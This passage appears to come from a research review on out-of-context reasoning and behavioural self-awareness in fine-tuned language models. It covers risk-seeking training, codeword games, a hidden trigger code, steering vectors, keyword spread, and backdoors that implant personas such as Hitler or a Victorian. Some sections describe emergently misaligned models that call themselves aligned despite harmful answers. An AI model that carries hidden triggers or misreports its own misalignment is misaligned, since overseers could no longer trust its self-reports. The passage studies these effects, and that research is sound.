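How high is harder to pin down. The paper describes the effect on other people as weaker than on the model itself in one place, and as similar in another. The measure was the gap between the scores of the risk-seeking and risk-averse models, and the size of that gap depends on where each person starts. Suppose that training adds 4 to the log-odds of a risky answer, or subtracts 4 in the reversed models, whoever the question is about. With invented starting points:

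| Question about | Untrained | Trained towards risk | Trained towards caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 3% | 63% | 0.1% | 63 points |
| Lucy | 30% | 96% | 1% | 95 points |
| A stunt performer | 90% | 99.8% | 14% | 86 points |

The push is the same in every row, but the gaps range from 63 to 95 points. With other starting points, the model itself would show the largest gap. A somewhat larger effect for "you" than for Lucy would therefore be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

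The next experiment is much better evidence. The team doubled the dataset by rewording each question to be about one of six other people, including Donald Trump and "my friend Janet", and answering it as ordinary GPT-4o would. Models trained on this data still described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, only slightly less strongly than before. The effect on other people almost disappeared. It also disappeared for people who were not in the training data, such as Freddie Mercury and "my supervisor Vikrant".

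A tendency to call everyone bold can't produce that result, and neither can different starting points, because the same people had shown the effect under the original training. The models had learned to restrict the change to "you". In a sense "you" works as a codename, much as "City 50337" does, and the extra training data taught the model what the codename doesn't refer to.

The seven test questions are all about risk or choosing, so they can't rule out a narrower form of the rival explanation, that the model might say "bold" about any aspect of itself, such as its prose style or its taste in food. The answers do fit the question to some extent. "Aggressive" and "reckless" made up 43% of the risk-seeking models' answers about risk tolerance, but less than 0.1% of their answers about choosing between two options. This difference would not appear if the models gave the same adjective in answer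 to every question.

### Does the degree match?

A model may appear to introspect if it can report how much risk it takes, and not just that it takes risks. Betley and colleagues trained models at a range of learning rates, which made some take more risks than others. They then compared each model's rating of its own risk-taking with its choices in 250 random pairs of lotteries. Among models trained on the same data, the correlation was 0.45 in one group and 0.67 in the other, with wide margins of error (0.03 to 0.74 and 0.34 to 0.86).

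The risk-seeking models trained on smaller datasets show a similar pattern:

| Chance of taking the riskier lottery | Self-rating, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 21 |
| 97% | 51, 53 and 54 |
| 98% | 57 |
| 99% | 66 |

The self-ratings follow exactly the same order as the behaviour, though these are only six results and the risk-averse models show no such order. Oddly, the self-rating triples from the first row to the last, while behaviour barely changes.

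A single push of varying strength would explain both facts. When a model already takes the risky option 95% of the time, a stronger push can't change its choices much, but it can still raise a self-rating that started near zero. The match in degree is real, but it doesn't separate the two explanations, because the strength of the push could determine both the behaviour and the report.

A better test would require many numbers at once. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 named characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos and Thor between refrigerators. Each character weighed five features, such as ceiling height. The team drew all 500 weights at random, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The training data showed only the choices, not the weights.

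When asked to imagine being each character and state the weights, the trained models gave answers that correlated with the weights they were actually using at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The untrained models' answers correlated with those weights at 0.10 and −0.01. A single constant shift can't encode 500 unrelated preferences, so the trained models must have learned something more detailed.

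It is less clear that the character names affected the results. Only Macbeth was shown choosing between condos, so a model could have learned that ceiling height counts against a condo, whoever is buying. Asking how Thor would choose a condo would give a wrong-name baseline. Plunkett and colleagues are agnostic about whether the models introspect. They point out that training on choices might also instil a disposition to report the matching weights without introspection.

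### Getting the user to say "bark"

The second main experiment in *Tell Me About Yourself* used a game called Make Me Say, in which one player tries to get the other to say a secret codeword without saying it first. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 winning conversations for each codeword and cut each conversation off before the word appeared. They kept only games in which the other player, GPT-4o mini, failed to guess the word afterwards. For "bark", GPT-4o mini's most common wrong guesses were "dog" and "tree".

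The fine-tuned models then picked "bark" from a list of 100 words more than 90% of the time. This is a good test because the list also contained "tree" and "forest", which would have been plausible answers for a model that had learned only the topic. The format was also new, since the training data was all conversations. The models could also define the word, and some wrote acrostics on it.

The models understood their goal less well. One question asked them to choose between five descriptions of it, presented in every possible order. The models trained on "spring" did badly, probably because one wrong option was to discuss the weather, which they often did. Models also rated "you said the codeword" about as highly as "the user said the codeword", although the model never says it in the training data. They seem to have learned an association with the word more than how the game works.

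A keyword cue could explain high ratings for any sentence containing "bark", so the team asked for the same rating when the user had *never* said "bark" and used that as the baseline. In another test, the model wrote a program to estimate the probability that a message came from one of its own users. Given the message "bark", these programs returned 0.67 on average. As a similar check, the team had the model write programs to recognise another model's users, and these returned 0.41 on average.

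Both averages would be 0.67 if the model only attached high numbers to "bark", and they would add up to 1 if it were fully consistent. The actual averages are 0.67 and 0.41, or 0.54 plus and minus 0.13. The model therefore has a small general bias towards high numbers (0.04 above an even chance) and a larger effect (0.13) that depends on whose users the question is about.

### RingBot

The team also trained models with two codewords, one for the model itself and one for when the system prompt told it to simulate "Quanta-Lingua", an invented name. Half the models had "bark" for themselves and "ring" for Quanta-Lingua, and the other half had the reverse, which truly re-paired the names and codewords. The models distinguished the two, assigning 82% probability to the right answer when asked whether they or Quanta-Lingua would steer a conversation towards a given codeword.

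Then the team added a name cue on purpose. For a question about "ring", they replaced the wrong answer with a made-up name such as "RingBot", which a model with no relevant training would obviously prefer:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Untrained GPT-4o, right answer | Fine-tuned, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta-Lingua | RingBot | 1% | 40% |
| You | RingBot | 1% | 18% |

Fine-tuning raised the odds of the right answer by a factor of roughly 66 for Quanta-Lingua and roughly 22 for "you" (the 1% used to calculate both is rounded), but the models still favoured the answer that the name suggested. Anyone who looked only at the final answers would conclude that the models had failed to learn the fact. If the codewords had been swapped, so that RingBot was the right answer, the same cue would have made the models appear to have learned it very well.

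Betley and colleagues suggest that the models learned less about "you" because they already had preconceptions about themselves and almost none about Quanta-Lingua. This is plausible, and it means a familiar subject can lower a score as well as raise it.

### "My behavior depends in an unusual way"

The clearest wording cue in the paper comes from an experiment on triggers. The model's codeword depended on an invented "SEP region code" in the user's message, which began with either 392 or 718. The team asked the model whether its behaviour depended "in an unusual way" on some feature of the user's message. They used 20 phrasings of the question and presented the two answer options in both orders.

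The models assigned 95% probability to the correct answer, yes. But models trained on the same conversations with the codes shuffled, so that the number predicted nothing, assigned it 75%. They had also learned to steer strangers towards odd words, and perhaps any model trained to do this tends to say yes when asked about unusual behaviour. The trigger itself accounts for the remaining 20 points. The 95% alone would badly overstate this effect, though it is still sizeable, raising the odds of a yes from 3 to 1 to 19 to 1.

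The models did no better than chance at naming the trigger when asked what the user's code would be if the model wanted to hear "bark". The team attributes this to the reversal curse. When the question began with one of the codes, the models described the matching codeword about as well as models with only one codeword did.

### One direction inside the model

Betley and colleagues did not look at how the models produce these answers. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, asked how small a change is enough. A layer of a neural network turns an input **x**, a long list of numbers, into an output W**x**, where W is a large table of weights. With the smallest possible LoRA add-on, a rank-1 adapter, the output becomes

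W**x** + s(**a**·**x**)**b**,

where **a** and **b** are trained lists of numbers and s is a fixed scale. The product **a**·**x** is a single number. A rank-1 adapter can therefore only push the output along one direction, **b**, though it can push harder for some inputs than for others. A steering vector is simpler still, because it adds the same **v** every time:

W**x** + **v**.

They tried these on risky choices, on insecure code and on Make Me Say, using models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. The figures are the proportion of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour:

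| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in the best single layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Steering vector extracted from the adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A single vector recovers nearly all of the rank-1 adapter's effect. The vectors for risk and insecure code had almost nothing in common. With the risk vector, 18% to 22% of answers to the code questions counted as correct, and with the code vector, 10% or 11% of answers to the risk questions did. Fine-tuning seems to have taught each model a topic, since a general ability to inspect itself would be expected to produce more overlap.

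The test questions make this reading more plausible. One asks whether the model writes "secure or insecure code", so a push towards insecurity is enough to produce the expected answer. Another lists ten words, and "ring" is the only obvious fit for a model biased towards rings. The original experiment's list of 100 words also included "jewel", "bell" and "circle". Bozoukov and colleagues asked no questions about other people, so they had no wrong-name baseline.

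Wang and colleagues had already tested constant vectors on the risk task and three others:

| Task | Where they added the vector | Did it match fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | The last position of every prompt | Yes |
| One hidden function | Only at the codename | Yes |
| One hidden city | Only at the codename | Yes |
| Risky choices only after a trigger | The last position of every prompt | Both learned the behaviour, and neither could report it |

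The first row is the clearest case of training that pushes a model in the same direction whatever the prompt. For the model trained to be safe, a vector extracted from the adapter most strongly favoured words including "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for reducing. "Clarinet" was also among them, for no evident reason.

The functions and cities are a weaker case, because someone has to decide where to add the vector. A vector extracted from the adapter had some success with the function 3x + 2 even when it was added everywhere, but that test used only one function, so a model steered towards "3x + 2" would pass whatever name the prompt contained. In the original experiment, GPT-3.5 had to distinguish 19 functions, and one vector added everywhere can't give each name a different definition.

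The last row does not explain the trigger result. Ordinary fine-tuning also failed to make Gemma 3 12B report its trigger, so there was no successful reporting for a vector to reproduce.

### Why training produces a constant push

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such pushes in many kinds of narrowly trained models. They compared each model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning as it read only the first few words of random web pages. From those differences and a few test conversations, another AI system identified the broad subject of the training for 30 of 33 models.

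Their explanation is that all the examples in a narrow dataset share a theme, so a model can improve its predictions by always favouring that theme. When they removed this push toward the theme, predictions got worse on the training data and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text. Mixing in even one ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened the push substantially, though in one model it also weakened what the training was supposed to teach.

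This fits what happened with Lucy. In the original risk data, the riskier answer was always right, so a permanent lean towards risk caused no mistakes. Once half the questions were about Donald Trump or Janet and had ordinary answers, that lean would have caused mistakes, so the model had to make it depend on "you". Nobody has looked inside those models to confirm this. They could still contain a constant vector, because Wang and colleagues found one that produced trigger-dependent behaviour.

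### Does a constant push count against reasoning?

Like the constant push towards German in the Pangolin example, a vector added to every prompt will normally raise the probability of "bold" for Lucy as well as for "you", unless later layers treat the two differently. If this is the mechanism, the wrong-name baseline should be high, as Betley and colleagues found before they added the other people.

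This counts against the claim that the model was reporting on *itself*, but not against the claim that it generalised from its training data. That data contained lotteries and answer letters, and the model had to find what the correct letters had in common and connect it with words like "bold" that appeared nowhere in the answers. A vector describes how the model stores the result. Whether to call this reasoning is partly a matter of taste, but either way the model inferred a trait from the choices, mostly during training.

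The same problem affects other research on self-report. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), the experimenters added vectors for various concepts to a model's internal activity and asked whether it had noticed an injected thought. They then asked it the same question about a different, fictional model in a written conversation. They found that, in many layers, the steered model reported injected thoughts in the other model about as often as in itself, even though it had no evidence about the other model.

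Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made the comparison on a larger scale, with twelve model configurations, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5. They showed each model the exact items from nine behavioural tests and asked how it would act. Its predictions correlated with its real behaviour at 0.24. Its predictions of how "capable AI agents in general" would act correlated with that behaviour at 0.28, and the average of *other* models' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.35. These results suggest that self-descriptions are usually generic unless something in the training makes them specific. They don't refute the experiment with many people, because most of this work used models without an implanted trait.

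How accurate a model's self-description looks can also depend on what the model was trained on and how it is asked. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six kinds of harmful material, which made it behave badly well beyond those subjects. They then asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad security or legal advice, chose the aligned one every time, even though, in ten attempts at each test question, they gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

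In a separate self-assessment, which combined four question formats into one score, the same three models did rate themselves as somewhat misaligned. They scored between 0.28 and 0.41, where 1 is fully misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the untrained model, so their scores were still nearer the aligned end. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) likewise found that self-assessments changed with behaviour as training made models worse and then better. The choice between two descriptions, used alone, would not have revealed the shift in the insecure-code model.

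## Keywords that already carry meaning

Many out-of-context tests repeat one keyword throughout the training data, much as Berglund and colleagues required certain phrases in their chatbot paraphrases. A word repeated that often can turn up in answers about other names. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, the study in which a model came to describe sand as vermilion, measured how far a single word spreads and what predicts the spread.

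### One strange text at a time

The experimenters had a language model write 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword included facts, stories, falsehoods and scrambled words. The keyword usually came at the end of the text.

The experiments used PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, all weak by today's standards. Each model trained on ordinary data in batches of eight examples, with a single strange text replacing one example in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. Training then restarted from the original model with the next text.

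After each run, they gave the model the start of a sentence on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is", and compared the keyword's probability with what it had been before training. For a keyword *k* and sentence openings *x*, the spread was the average of

P_after(k | x) / P_before(k | x).

A ratio can be large even when the absolute change is small. If "vermilion" goes from 0.001% to 0.1%, the score is 100, but the word still appears in only one in a thousand answers. The experimenters therefore also sampled some answers and confirmed that the keywords appeared more often.

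Of eight measurements of the texts, including length and reading difficulty, the best predictor of whether a keyword spread to the test sentences was the probability the model gave it in its own text before training on that text. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 spread, and those above it hardly did. This held in all three model families. Spread was measured as the ratio of the keyword's probability in the test sentences after training to its probability there before. Dividing by the earlier probability can't have created the pattern within a single keyword, because all 110 of its texts shared the same test sentences and so the same starting probabilities.

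So the most surprising words spread furthest into unrelated contexts. This doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that models learn half-known facts faster, because that evidence is about how quickly a model learns a fact, not how far the fact spreads afterward.

To test whether surprise was the cause, the experimenters took the 48 texts whose keywords had spread most and rewrote them to lead up to the keyword gradually. For example, a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion now mentioned a bright red-orange first. The median spread fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in the other two models, and all three still learned the original text. Some of the fall is probably regression to the mean, since the experimenters had picked the most extreme cases. But plain rewrites and lists of consequences didn't reduce the spread as much.

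They could not explain the effect. A surprising word may require a larger update to the model, since its probability has to rise from perhaps 1 in 100,000 to near certainty. In PaLM 2, the spread did grow in step with memorization over the first few training steps, but in Gemma and Llama it did not.

### What this means for a test with one task word

If all the sentences about Pangolin contain "German", the fine-tuned model may bring up German more often for every chatbot, which would raise the wrong-name baseline. The size of the increase should depend on how surprising the word is where it appears. In "Pangolin answers in German", the words "answers in" already suggest a language, so the probability of "German" may well be above the 1-in-1,000 threshold. In "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", nothing before "German" suggests a language. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities could check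 each sentence before training.

Meaningless names may make this problem worse. An untrained model presumably assigns "German" a higher probability after "Fritz answers in" than after "Pangolin answers in". Replacing Fritz with Pangolin removes a name cue but makes the keyword more surprising, so the trained model may produce it more often after other names too. This is an inference, since the experimenters did not vary names in this way, but it is a good reason to measure the wrong-name baseline even when the names are random.

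A fair baseline also has to use the same everyday request as the test, with a different chatbot's name. Colour words spread much less into sentences about jobs or countries than into other sentences about colour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) likewise found that harmful behaviour spread more to prompts that the untrained model represented as similar to the training prompts. A geography question could therefore produce no German even if the model answered everyday requests in German under every other chatbot's name.

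Leading up to the keyword gradually might help here too. For example, mentioning Berlin before "German" makes "German" less surprising, but it also gives the model another clue to the task.

These results have two limitations. First, the score counts how often a model says a word, and saying "German" is much easier than replying in German. Keyword spread is therefore a bigger threat to tests with one-word answers, including some of the self-description questions. Second, the experimenters mostly trained on one text at a time. When they trained on two together, each keyword spread as much as before, but the two texts always had different themes. A set of chatbot descriptions has only one theme, and similar facts might interfere with each other more.

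### Bird names from 1838

In some experiments, a word's existing meaning produces the result. Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported several in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since fallen out of use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". The model then took on a broad nineteenth-century persona.

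The training examples contained only requests for a bird and bird names in reply. GPT-4.1 must have learned in pretraining that these names date from Audubon's time, and without that knowledge, fine-tuning on them would not have made it behave like a Victorian. But the model had the same knowledge before fine-tuning and did not behave that way, so the fine-tuning was also necessary.

Clarke and colleagues controlled for other features of the data that could explain the result, such as the birds, the short answers and Audubon himself. They answered the same requests with a second set of names from the same book that are still current, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk". In their data, requests from a user called Michael got the archaic names, and requests from James or Alice got the current ones. They then asked the model ten general questions, and another language model judged whether each answer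 showed a nineteenth-century persona.

| Names in the training data | Qwen3-8B answering Michael | Gemma 3 4B answering Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 600 examples with archaic names | 8.1% | At most 10% |
| The same 600, plus 20,000 with current names | 71.9% | 77.3% |

The rate stayed low when other users asked. Michael's examples differed from Alice's only in the user's name and in using archaic bird names instead of current ones. The name "Michael" has no obvious link to the nineteenth century, so the archaic bird names are much more likely to be the cause. Repeating the test with the archaic names in Alice's examples would show which difference was responsible.

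More surprisingly, the archaic names had very little effect without the current ones. Longer training doesn't explain the rise in Gemma's score, because Gemma scored only 7.7% on the same total number of examples when just 100 of them were archaic. The original experiment had also found a much weaker effect in open-weight models than in GPT-4.1.

Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple regression. In a stripped-down version, the strength of the persona is

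w_bird × (is this a request for a bird?) + w_Michael × (is this from Michael?),

where each question counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If all the examples are requests for birds from Michael, the data fix only the sum of the two weights, and the model can put most of it on the bird request. It then has no reason to sound old-fashioned when Michael asks about something else. Alice's examples are also requests for birds, but with modern answers, so they push w_bird towards zero and leave w_Michael to account for the difference.

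This matters for anyone who mixes comparison data into a training set, because that data can change what the model learns as well as what experimenters can measure. In the risk experiment, ordinary answers about other people stopped the model from describing everyone as bold. Here, ordinary answers for other users made the effect much stronger for Michael. To measure the effect of the current names alone, experimenters have to train on them separately. When Clarke and colleagues did so, at most 4.9% of answers showed the persona.

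*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes another dataset from the original study that works similarly, a list of numbers paired with cities. The model learns to reply "Danzig" when asked for a place related to the number 91. The training text contains no politics, but the fine-tuned model brings up, unprompted, German nationalism and imperial and Nazi-era history. The experimenters reproduced this in Qwen3-14B.

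Danzig is the German name for what is now the Polish city of Gdańsk, so training on "Gdańsk" instead would change only the word and keep the number and the place. If the nationalism then disappeared, the word "Danzig" would have been its source.

### The same examples in the prompt

If these associations already exist, putting the examples in a model's prompt might be enough to trigger them, without training on those examples. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tried this in a 2026 follow-up, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. In one test, they filled the prompt with harmless biographical questions and answers about Adolf Hitler, on topics such as musical taste and birthplace, without naming him. After about six of these, Llama answered as Hitler on half of a set of questions about its identity. Its answers to unrelated questions also became less benign. When the prompt instead contained facts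 about US presidents, 40% to 60% of responses fit the president after 32 examples.

The bird names, German cities and Israeli dishes (a third dataset from the original study) produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the method needs a coherent character that is well represented in the pretraining data. Hitler and Lincoln are such characters, but a list of old bird names doesn't describe any particular person.

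That may be right, though the datasets also differ in form. The biographical answers are about the speaker, as in "I was born in Austria", while the bird names only answer questions about birds. A model could reasonably treat 90 bird answers as a finished quiz and answer the next question normally. Testing with first-person statements by a nineteenth-century birdwatcher would help separate the two explanations.

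The follow-up also includes a good re-pairing. The team put markers around the Hitler facts and mixed them with unmarked answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The persona appeared mainly when the test question had markers too. When the team moved the markers to the assistant's answers, the pattern reversed, so the markers had no fixed meaning. But the model responded faster to whichever set had the markers. If the team had run only one version, they could easily have mistaken this general effect for something about Hitler.

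If a model succeeds when the examples are in the prompt, it can already infer the persona from them. This doesn't make the fine-tuning result spurious, because the model still has to get the examples from somewhere. The model may also use a different process in the prompt than it does after fine-tuning. The team's early findings suggest that a model given facts in the prompt sometimes treats the task as imitating someone. In the vermilion experiments, the link between how surprising a keyword was and how far it spread was much weaker when the text was in the prompt.

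If GPT-4.1 adopts a Victorian manner after training on bird names, but not when the same names appear in its prompt, the association is not enough to produce that manner without a change to the weights.

### Southern and coastal sports teams

An association that seems obvious to people may also have no effect on a model. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested whether training a model to prefer certain sports teams would also change its political beliefs. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples in which it named a team from the American South as its favourite, and another on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern model would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

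Both models' political answers differed from the untrained model's but mostly matched each other. On nine questions fixed in advance, each with a scale from 0 to 9, neither model moved clearly to the left or right. Both supported gun rights more strongly than before and often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, where the untrained model gave 5.

The coastal model had the same shift on guns as the Southern model, so Southern teams can't be the reason for it. If the Southern model had been compared only with an untrained baseline, the shift would have looked like a successful prediction.

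Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, since they trained on nothing else and the untrained model normally denies having any. They may also have become less coherent. One model explained its score on abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". After rating gay marriage 1 out of 9, the Southern model sometimes wrote that it had meant 9.

Incoherence could even be mistaken for a political shift. The untrained model almost always gave gay marriage 9 out of 9, so random noise could only lower that score, which would look like a move to the right. Its score on ICE started near the middle, so noise could raise or lower it.

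The result is weaker evidence against the association itself. South Carolina is both Southern and coastal, so the two sets of teams may have overlapped. The experiment also didn't test whether untrained Qwen connects these teams with politics. It could have done so by asking the model to guess how a Clemson fan and a Boston fan would each answer the nine questions.

### When an association is a confound

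A pretrained association is a confound when it yields the answer without the trained fact. If the result changes with the trained fact, the association is part of the mechanism. This is the case for the bird names, although they depend on pretraining far more than Pangolin does.

Deleting a fact from the training data does not always show whether a model reasoned from that fact or relied on a pretrained association, because an association like Fritz's link with German can have no visible effect until training brings it out. A more revealing test is to replace the fact with a different one and check whether the answer changes to match.

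| Trained fact | Replacement | Result after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Fritz answers in German (invented example) | Pangolin answers in German | Fritz still answers in German |
| Michael gets archaic bird names | Michael gets current ones | Modern answers expected |
| The model likes Southern teams | The model likes coastal teams | Much the same politics |

The first row describes a confound. The second describes a mechanism, and its result is inferred from how the models answered James and Alice. In the third, there is no sign that the association between regions and politics had any effect.

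The log-odds calculation from the earlier sections shows where each kind of association enters. Treat each bird name as a piece of evidence about the period:

log-odds of a nineteenth-century persona = b + the sum of ln[P(name | nineteenth century) / P(name | today)].

The experimenters' choice of names doesn't change the starting point, *b*. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 10,000, and each archaic name is three times as likely from a nineteenth-century speaker as from a modern one. If the names count as independent evidence, ten of them multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which makes the persona 86% likely. Ten names that are equally common in both periods leave the odds unchanged. The starting odds and the threefold ratio are invented, and real models probably combine evidence less neatly, but an association in *b* is still a confound, while one in the ratios is part of how the model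 interprets its training data.

The same experiment can have both. Any model would be likely to give an old-fashioned answer to a test question about what a gentleman should wear to a ball. This would raise *b*, and the increase would show up in the untrained baseline.

Current bird names are also not the best replacement, because the model would have given a modern answer anyway. Names from a different period would be a stricter test, since the persona should then move to that period. The facts about US presidents come closer to this test, because different biographies produced answers suited to different eras, though only with the biographies in the prompt.

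There is also evidence that associations from pretraining can help a model learn facts that those associations don't contain. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) used random one-to-one mappings to derive new relations from ones that 11 models had already learned. Fine-tuned models generalized a new relation better when a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, could recover the answers to the old relation before fine-tuning. The pattern held with new random mappings, so it did not depend on a few lucky pairings.

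The old structure also affected the fine-tuned models' mistakes. Their wrong answers were among the probe's three highest-ranked answers 21.5% of the time, versus 8.8% in a shuffled comparison.

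## Nonsense words, invented people and new tokens

The bird-name result depended on what GPT-4.1 had already learned about the words. Other experimenters have tried to build tests from material that means nothing to the model. Treutlein and colleagues did this in part by labeling real cities with random numbers. Others invent the facts as well, but they differ in how much meaning they leave in the words. Some use ordinary words as names for imaginary people, some replace nearly every content word with nonsense, and one team added new tokens to the model's vocabulary.

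Models often score badly on such tests, possibly because nonsense is hard to learn. If so, the low scores are weak evidence that earlier successes with real names came from shortcuts.

### Where was Russ's spouse born?

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine two invented facts when they have to answer immediately, without writing out the intermediate step. They made up 693 chains of three names. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The two-hop question is which city Russ's spouse was born in.

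The cities have names like Showing, Active and Nobody because the team wanted every name to be a single token for Llama 3. These words have plenty of pretrained associations, but "Russ" has no obvious link to "Showing".

The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For 450 of the chains, the training data included both the separate facts and the two-hop question, sometimes with the intermediate step written out, so the models had practice answering two-hop questions. For the other 243 chains, the data contained only the separate facts, each in 30 phrasings, and the team kept the two-hop questions for the test.

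The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but their accuracy was 0% when they couldn't.

A count of correct answers can miss a weak preference, as the coin test showed. For Llama and Qwen, the team also compared the probability of the right city with that of answers shuffled from other test questions. The two were nearly identical throughout training, so the models showed no preference for the right city, which is stronger evidence of failure than a score of zero.

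The model may fail because it looks up the facts in the wrong order. It processes text through a stack of layers, and if the fact about Hay is stored in an earlier layer than the fact about Russ, the model identifies Hay too late to look up Hay's birthplace. If that were the only problem, the model should still have answered about half the questions correctly, because the facts would have been in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama by training the marriages into earlier layers than the birthplaces, but the model still failed. They also rewarded the model for representing "Hay" internally when it read about Russ's spouse. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

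### Facts that share a document

Llama answered some two-hop questions correctly when both facts in a chain always appeared in the same training document. Adding a sentence or two about the couple's heights and hobbies between the facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten reduced it to chance, though Llama still assigned slightly higher probabilities to the right answers.

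Balesni and colleagues count this as two-hop reasoning, but their own explanation gives a reason to doubt it. When the model trains on such a document, it predicts "Showing" with "Russ" still in its context, so it can learn a direct link from Russ to Showing that doesn't depend on Hay. The result with three other couples doesn't rule this out, because a model that only linked Russ with the four cities in the same document could be right a quarter of the time.

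A better test would have every document mention a second city, such as the one where Russ and Hay went on holiday, and check whether the model still picks the birthplace.

Llama also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts, mixed with facts about ten other chains. This is not out-of-context reasoning as defined here, but it shows that Llama can sometimes reason about a city with a name as strange as Showing.

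### One invented fact and one real one

In the last experiment, only the first fact was invented. Llama learned, for instance, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and was then asked who created that language. It had to recall from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. The team built 17 datasets of this kind, each with about 20 invented facts.

| Facts | Two-hop accuracy without written steps |
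|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate documents | 0% |
| Both invented, in the same document | Above zero |
| First invented, second known from pretraining | About 20% |

The 20% score understates how well Llama combined the facts. Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones, so combining them perfectly would have given a score of about 64% (0.99 × 0.65). The actual score was a little under a third of that maximum.

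Balesni and colleagues' claim that no shortcut could produce an above-chance score here is too strong. In another of their examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is one of the most common Finnish surnames. If the dataset pairs names and countries like this, an untrained model could guess Finland and answer questions about it. The comparison with shuffled answers would not reveal this, because the surname favours the right answer over the shuffled ones. An untrained baseline would reveal it, and so would changing Nadia's country of birth to Peru. The surname is unrelated to Scala, though, so this problem probably affects only some of the 17 datasets.

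Balesni and colleagues were surprised that a real second fact helped, and they could not explain it. Differences in learning rate, number of passes and paraphrasing did not account for the gap. They suspect that the model's internal representation of "Hay" when it is about to write the name differs from the one it needs to look up a fact about Hay. "Scala" presumably appeared in both roles many times in the pretraining data. But both the linking name and the fact about it were familiar, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Teaching Llama an invented fact about Scala, such as an official flower, would do so.

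Whatever the explanation, Llama recalled the invented birthplaces perfectly but could not use them, while it recalled the real facts two-thirds of the time and could sometimes use them. Invented material can therefore lower a score for reasons other than the loss of a shortcut.

### Two-hop questions about real people

Real names cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which a model might give because Johansson is American. Balesni and colleagues filtered out such questions when they tested 19 models on a public set of questions about real people and organisations. They left out either the first name or its relation to the next entity, and dropped any question that a model could still answer. This catches names that suggest the answer by themselves, but it misses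 cues that help without being enough alone, and questions that a model has memorised whole. According to earlier work they cite, memorisation explains most but not all of the success on such questions.

Newer models are much better at this. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote new questions about facts that models already know. One asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. The name "Tesla" hardly suggests the answer, radon, so this question is harder to guess from the name than the one about Johansson. Answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop and 34% of the three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

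These are the most recent scores, from late 2025, and they make it hard to read the 0% for Russ and Hay as a general limit on language models. But they don't show that Gemini 3 Pro could combine two facts learned separately in fine-tuning, because every fact in Greenblatt's questions came from pretraining.

### Gruds are a type of abmes

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced every noun, verb and adjective, not just the names, with a made-up word. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes", and warm-blooded became "rony". The made-up words had four or five letters and followed English sound patterns, to limit problems with tokenization.

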